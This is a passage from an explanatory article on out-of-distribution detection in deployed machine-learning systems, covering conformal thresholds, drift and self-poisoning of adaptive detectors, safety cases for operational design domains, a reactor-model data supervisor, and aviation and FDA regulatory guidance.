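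The first position is right about the pretraining data as a reference set. When the data include a little of almost everything, few inputs lie strictly outside them, and nobody can check an input against an unpublished collection. But rare cases remain a problem even when the data include them. Suppose a disease appears in one in ten million training images and one in a hundred images at a specialist clinic. The weight ratio of Aaronson and colleagues is then 0.00001, and their guarantee would require roughly 100,000 times as many training images as without the shift.

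The smaller reference sets also still matter. Yang and colleagues report that examples in the prompt can help less when they differ from the new input. Broad pretraining also did not make three table models tested by Wu and colleagues less dependent on the rows they were given. New sources lowered the AUROC of the confidence score by 8.5 to 9.2 percentage points for these models, but by only 5.1 and 2.1 points for two models trained on each table in the ordinary way.

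Events after a model's training data end are a good reason for caution but a weaker reason to use outlier detection. A photograph of a newly invented machine may look unusual, but a question about who leads a country looks the same before and after an election, even though the correct answer has changed. A test for unusual text would therefore miss the problem, which would be found by comparing the election date with the training cutoff.

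## 2020 to 2026: outlier detectors in working systems

A hospital that runs an outlier detector alongside its predictor has to set a threshold, keep it up to date, and decide what to do about the patients the detector flags. All three tasks are harder when outliers are rare.

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are foreign. A detector that catches 60% of the foreign inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones will catch 60 foreign inputs and miss 40. It will also raise 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine will be right. That proportion depends heavily on the share of inputs that are foreign, called the base rate.

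| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |

If 1% of inputs are foreign, a detector that catches 60% of them would have to wrongly flag only about 0.6% of ordinary inputs for half its alarms to be right. But a threshold that strict would normally catch fewer foreign inputs.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed false alarm rate

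Most outlier scores, including LOF, have no natural threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, solve this by comparing each new score with those of ordinary examples that the detector did not learn from, called the calibration set. If there are $n$ calibration examples $X_i$, and a higher score $s$ means a more unusual input, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

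$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i : s(X_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose three of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score. The p-value is (1 + 3)/100, or 0.04. A detector that flags p-values of 0.05 or less would flag this input.

If the new input is ordinary and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is therefore in the top five exactly 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. This assumes that the 100 examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

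Fitting the detector to the calibration examples breaks this assumption, so *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) lists a second requirement, that the training and calibration data be kept separate. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest training example. If the calibration examples are in the training set, each one is its own nearest neighbour and scores zero, so the detector would flag nearly every new input.

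The guarantee applies only to false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would also flag 5% of ordinary inputs, but it would catch only 5% of outliers.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, and Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" set can give a much higher rate. With 99 calibration scores, nearly one user in ten would have a rate above 8%, but with 999 almost none would. Bates and colleagues derive stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of users, such as 90%, though users may detect fewer outliers with them.

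Bates and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values of $m$ new inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. They prove that, on average, no more than a share $q$ of the flagged inputs are ordinary. But the procedure needs a large calibration set. Flagging 60 of 10,000 inputs with $q$ at 10%, for example, requires p-values of 0.0006 or less, which are impossible with fewer than 1,666 calibration scores.

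Robots raise a similar problem because a monitor may check a robot many times during a single task. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 99% of successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates the monitor on whole successful runs, so the limit applies to the chance of any false alarm during a run.

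### When ordinary inputs change

The guarantee concerns only ordinary inputs, so foreign inputs do not affect it, but a change in the ordinary ones does. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which tests conformal thresholds on phishing and spam emails, shows that after such a change the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the intended rate and $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of ordinary inputs. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions assign to any event. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the false alarm rate could reach 15%, which in the first example would mean 1,485 false alarms instead of 495.

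Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested thresholds set on training data in 96 combinations of data and network, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of ordinary inputs flagged 19.4% of ordinary test inputs. Balachandran attributes this to drift, because the spread of the features had changed. But much of the image data came from public collections such as CIFAR-10, whose training and test photographs have the same source. The detector's feature rescaling and some of the networks were fitted to the training data, which could also have made training inputs look too ordinary. Setting the thresholds on data held back from training would correct for this fitting, but not for real drift.

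### Updating a detector on unlabelled data

An obvious remedy, repeatedly resetting the threshold using recent inputs, can let foreign inputs through because their high scores raise the threshold. Suppose a detector always flags the highest 5% of recent scores, and 10% of recent inputs are foreign, all with higher scores than any ordinary input. The detector then accepts half the foreign inputs.

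Some detectors also update their stored examples. One design adds the most ordinary-looking live inputs to its bank of inliers, so an outlier added by mistake makes similar outliers look ordinary. Another adds the most unusual-looking share of every batch to a bank of presumed outliers. When a batch contains no outliers, the detector adds ordinary inputs to that bank. Similar ordinary inputs then look like outliers and are more likely to be added later.

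Balachandran calls this self-poisoning. Let $\rho$ be the share of the outlier bank that is really ordinary. The share of new additions that are ordinary closely followed a straight line, $a+b\rho$. The bank stops changing when its new additions have the same mix as the bank itself, so that $\rho=a+b\rho$, which gives

$$\rho^*=\frac{a}{1-b}$$

The measured values of $a$ (about 0.05) and $b$ (0.945) give a $\rho^*$ of 0.91. If $b$ were 0.5, $\rho^*$ would be only 0.10. In the experiments, more than 90% of the outlier bank was indeed ordinary inputs when outliers were uncommon and arrived in bursts. The detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates, and 0.114 lower when Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds. AUROC fell by only 0.026 in the design that updates a bank of inliers.

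Balachandran's fix, WARDEN, selects what to add by comparing each input with a fixed reserve of ordinary examples instead of with the bank. This kept ordinary examples to at most 11% of the outlier bank in the main experiments, but the updates did not improve detection. Even adding thousands of genuine inliers to an inlier bank changed the AUROC by less than 0.005, so new examples could do little to improve these detectors.

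The threshold can still need updating. Balachandran's method for updating it, CDC, estimates an upper limit on the share of outliers in recent data and flags fewer inputs to allow for it. If the intended false alarm rate is 10% and at most 5% of inputs are outliers, CDC flags at most the top 9.5% of inputs. Even if every flagged input were ordinary, they would make up at most 10% (9.5/95) of the ordinary inputs. In tests where drift mattered, CDC flagged 4.2% of ordinary inputs on average. It typically caught about two thirds as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled data.

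### A ceiling without labels

Some loss is unavoidable in the worst case, because drift and outliers can look identical in unlabelled data. Let $\alpha$ be the allowed false alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of live inputs that are outliers. Balachandran proves that a detector that keeps to $\alpha$ under drift, without labels, may be unable to catch more than this share of outliers:

$$\kappa=\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

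If a detector receives 10,000 inputs with $\alpha$ at 10% and $\pi$ at 5%, 500 of them are outliers. If those outliers have the same scores as the most unusual 10% of ordinary inputs, then 1,450 inputs have scores in that range, made up of the 500 outliers and 950 of the 9,500 ordinary inputs. The same scores could occur with no outliers if the ordinary inputs had drifted, and the detector would then be allowed to flag only 1,000 of the 1,450. Since it can't distinguish the two cases, the same limit applies to both, and it catches at most 1,000/1,450, or 69%, of the outliers.

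The ceiling applies only to outliers that score like unusual inliers. On Balachandran's easier test data, CDC often exceeded it. With labels for the live data, a detector could catch all 500 outliers while staying within the allowed false alarm rate.

### From approved conditions to training data

Safety engineers usually start with the conditions in which a system has to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). For a driverless car, these might include certain roads, a maximum wind speed and a range of rainfall. The developers then collect training data to cover those conditions and assemble a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe within them.

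*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws the relationship as a set of regions. W is everything the system could encounter. C is the operational design domain (ODD), a part of W. M is the part of C that the model covers, and the regions labelled B are gaps inside M where the model has failed to learn. The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for a European car. The last column of the table below gives the likely result of comparing each sign with the training images.

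| Traffic sign | Region | Likely result of an outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign | Outside C | Flag, unless it resembles a European sign |
| A rare European sign with few training images | In C but outside M | Possibly flag |
| A sign the model failed to learn despite having the data | In B | Accept |

So an outlier test is most likely to miss the signs in B, because they look like the training data. It can also miss conditions outside C that don't affect the input. A camera image may look normal when the wind is above the approved limit, so the car also needs a wind sensor.

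Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in-distribution" as safe and "out-of-distribution" as unsafe. A system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely even if its safety case doesn't cover it. They recommend setting a measurable requirement early, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

### A data supervisor for reactor models

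Fuel in a nuclear reactor can overheat if a coolant pump slows down. The temperature at the centre of the fuel is hard to measure directly, so engineers may want a neural network to estimate it from the coolant's flow and its temperature above the core. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023) built a "data supervisor" called LADDR for deciding when to accept such a network's estimates, and described it in the Idaho National Laboratory report *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*.

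LADDR gives each prediction a reliability score that is 1 at a training example and falls exponentially with distance. The distance includes the predicted fuel temperature as well as the two inputs, so the score also falls when the predicted temperature differs from those of similar training examples. For each variable, the user sets the distance at which the score drops to 0.2. LADDR rejects predictions that score below 0.5. If the user sets a distance of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.08.

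Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on simulations of an experimental reactor with two pumps. In the training data, one pump slowed, but never below 51.6% of its normal speed. They tested the network on similar events and on more severe ones, in which the pump slowed to 38.7% or less. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10°C of the simulated temperature.

| | Similar events | More severe events |
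|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Wrong estimates accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Correct estimates rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong estimates rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Error rate before filtering | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Error rate among accepted estimates | 4.4% | 5.5% |

LADDR caught about 90% of the wrong estimates in the severe events, but it also rejected half of all estimates, and 52% of those it rejected were correct. Chen and colleagues accept these rejections because they think a prediction without enough training data to support it should be rejected even if it is right.

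They call the error rate among accepted estimates "peril" and the share of correct estimates that LADDR rejects "degradation". On the training events, the settings that reduced peril to zero rejected 10.5% of the correct estimates. The settings that accepted every correct estimate had a peril of 11.6%. They deliberately used a poor network so that LADDR would have errors to find. The comparison used only three variables, and it is unclear how well the method would work with many more, since distances become less informative as variables are added.

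### What aviation and medical authorities ask for

Chemical regulators have used applicability domains for about two decades, but regulators are still developing rules for AI in aircraft and medical devices. In late 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which were open for public comment until March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

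EASA's existing guidance connects approved conditions to the training data. Its concept paper on machine learning has a section on the operational design domain. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises the certification guidance as requiring developers to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the training distribution. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, covers out-of-distribution detection under both safety assessment and runtime monitoring.

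*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) states that developers must also show that their data cover the whole ODD. This quickly becomes difficult, since ten conditions with ten levels each give ten billion combinations. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the model.

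The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the coming year, up from second-tier priority on the previous year's list (Nick Paul Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

In the draft, the FDA expects manufacturers to have a plan to monitor their devices and deal with changes in performance, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, an article by the law firm Fenwick. Such changes can come from new patient populations, new disease patterns or changes in the equipment that supplies the inputs. The head of the FDA's device centre told MedTech Dive that developers must train and validate a model on data that reflect the patients it is meant for.

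The FDA has separately asked for advice on measuring how AI-enabled medical devices perform once in use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports the agency's concern that tests on past data don't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. In August 2026 the FDA also invited comments on monitoring devices that use generative AI.

Unlike flagging unusual patients, monitoring performance requires finding out which predictions were right, and it can reveal a rise in errors among patients who look ordinary.

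### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to an outlier is to abstain, as in selective prediction. The Alan Turing Institute's *Out-of-Domain Detection* gives the example of a chatbot for managing diabetes that declines questions about other conditions. If the detector is too strict, the chatbot also declines patients' legitimate questions about diabetes, and users may reword a question to get around it. The check typically adds 10 to 50 milliseconds per query, which matters little in a chat but may matter in a fast control system, since a car at 100 km/h covers 1.4 metres in 50 milliseconds.

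A moving vehicle's control system can't decline to answer, so it needs a fallback. Hodge and colleagues describe systems that hand control to a simpler safety controller when they predict danger. This usually lowers performance, for example by making a car slow down or stop, and stopping on a motorway can be dangerous too. The fallback also has to work on the input that caused the flag. If mud covers the camera, a simpler controller that uses the same camera won't help.

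The third option is to have a person review the input, as when an insurer sends unusual claims to a specialist. If each check takes five minutes, reviewing the 555 alarms in the first example takes 46 hours to find 60 foreign inputs. Reviewers may also become less careful when eight out of nine alarms are false.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often flagged predictions are wrong. Let $e$ be the probability that a flagged prediction is wrong, $C_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong prediction and $C_r$ the cost of a check. If checking always corrects the error, it is worthwhile when

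$$e\,C_w > C_r$$

Suppose the predictor gets all 60 flagged foreign inputs and 5% of the 495 flagged ordinary ones wrong. Then about 85 of the 555 flagged predictions are wrong, so $e$ is 15%. A check that costs $10 is worthwhile if a wrong prediction costs more than about $65.

The best response to an outlier can also depend on its cause, which a single outlier score doesn't identify. A self-driving car could slow down and read a blurred traffic sign again from closer, but that won't help if its model was never trained on that kind of sign.

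People's answers can also provide labels for retraining the predictor and resetting the threshold. But if they check only flagged inputs, they learn nothing about the outliers the detector missed. Checking a random sample of accepted inputs would help, but it takes a lot of work when outliers are rare. In the first example, the detector accepts 9,445 inputs, including 40 foreign ones, so a sample of 100 would contain a foreign input only about 35% of the time.
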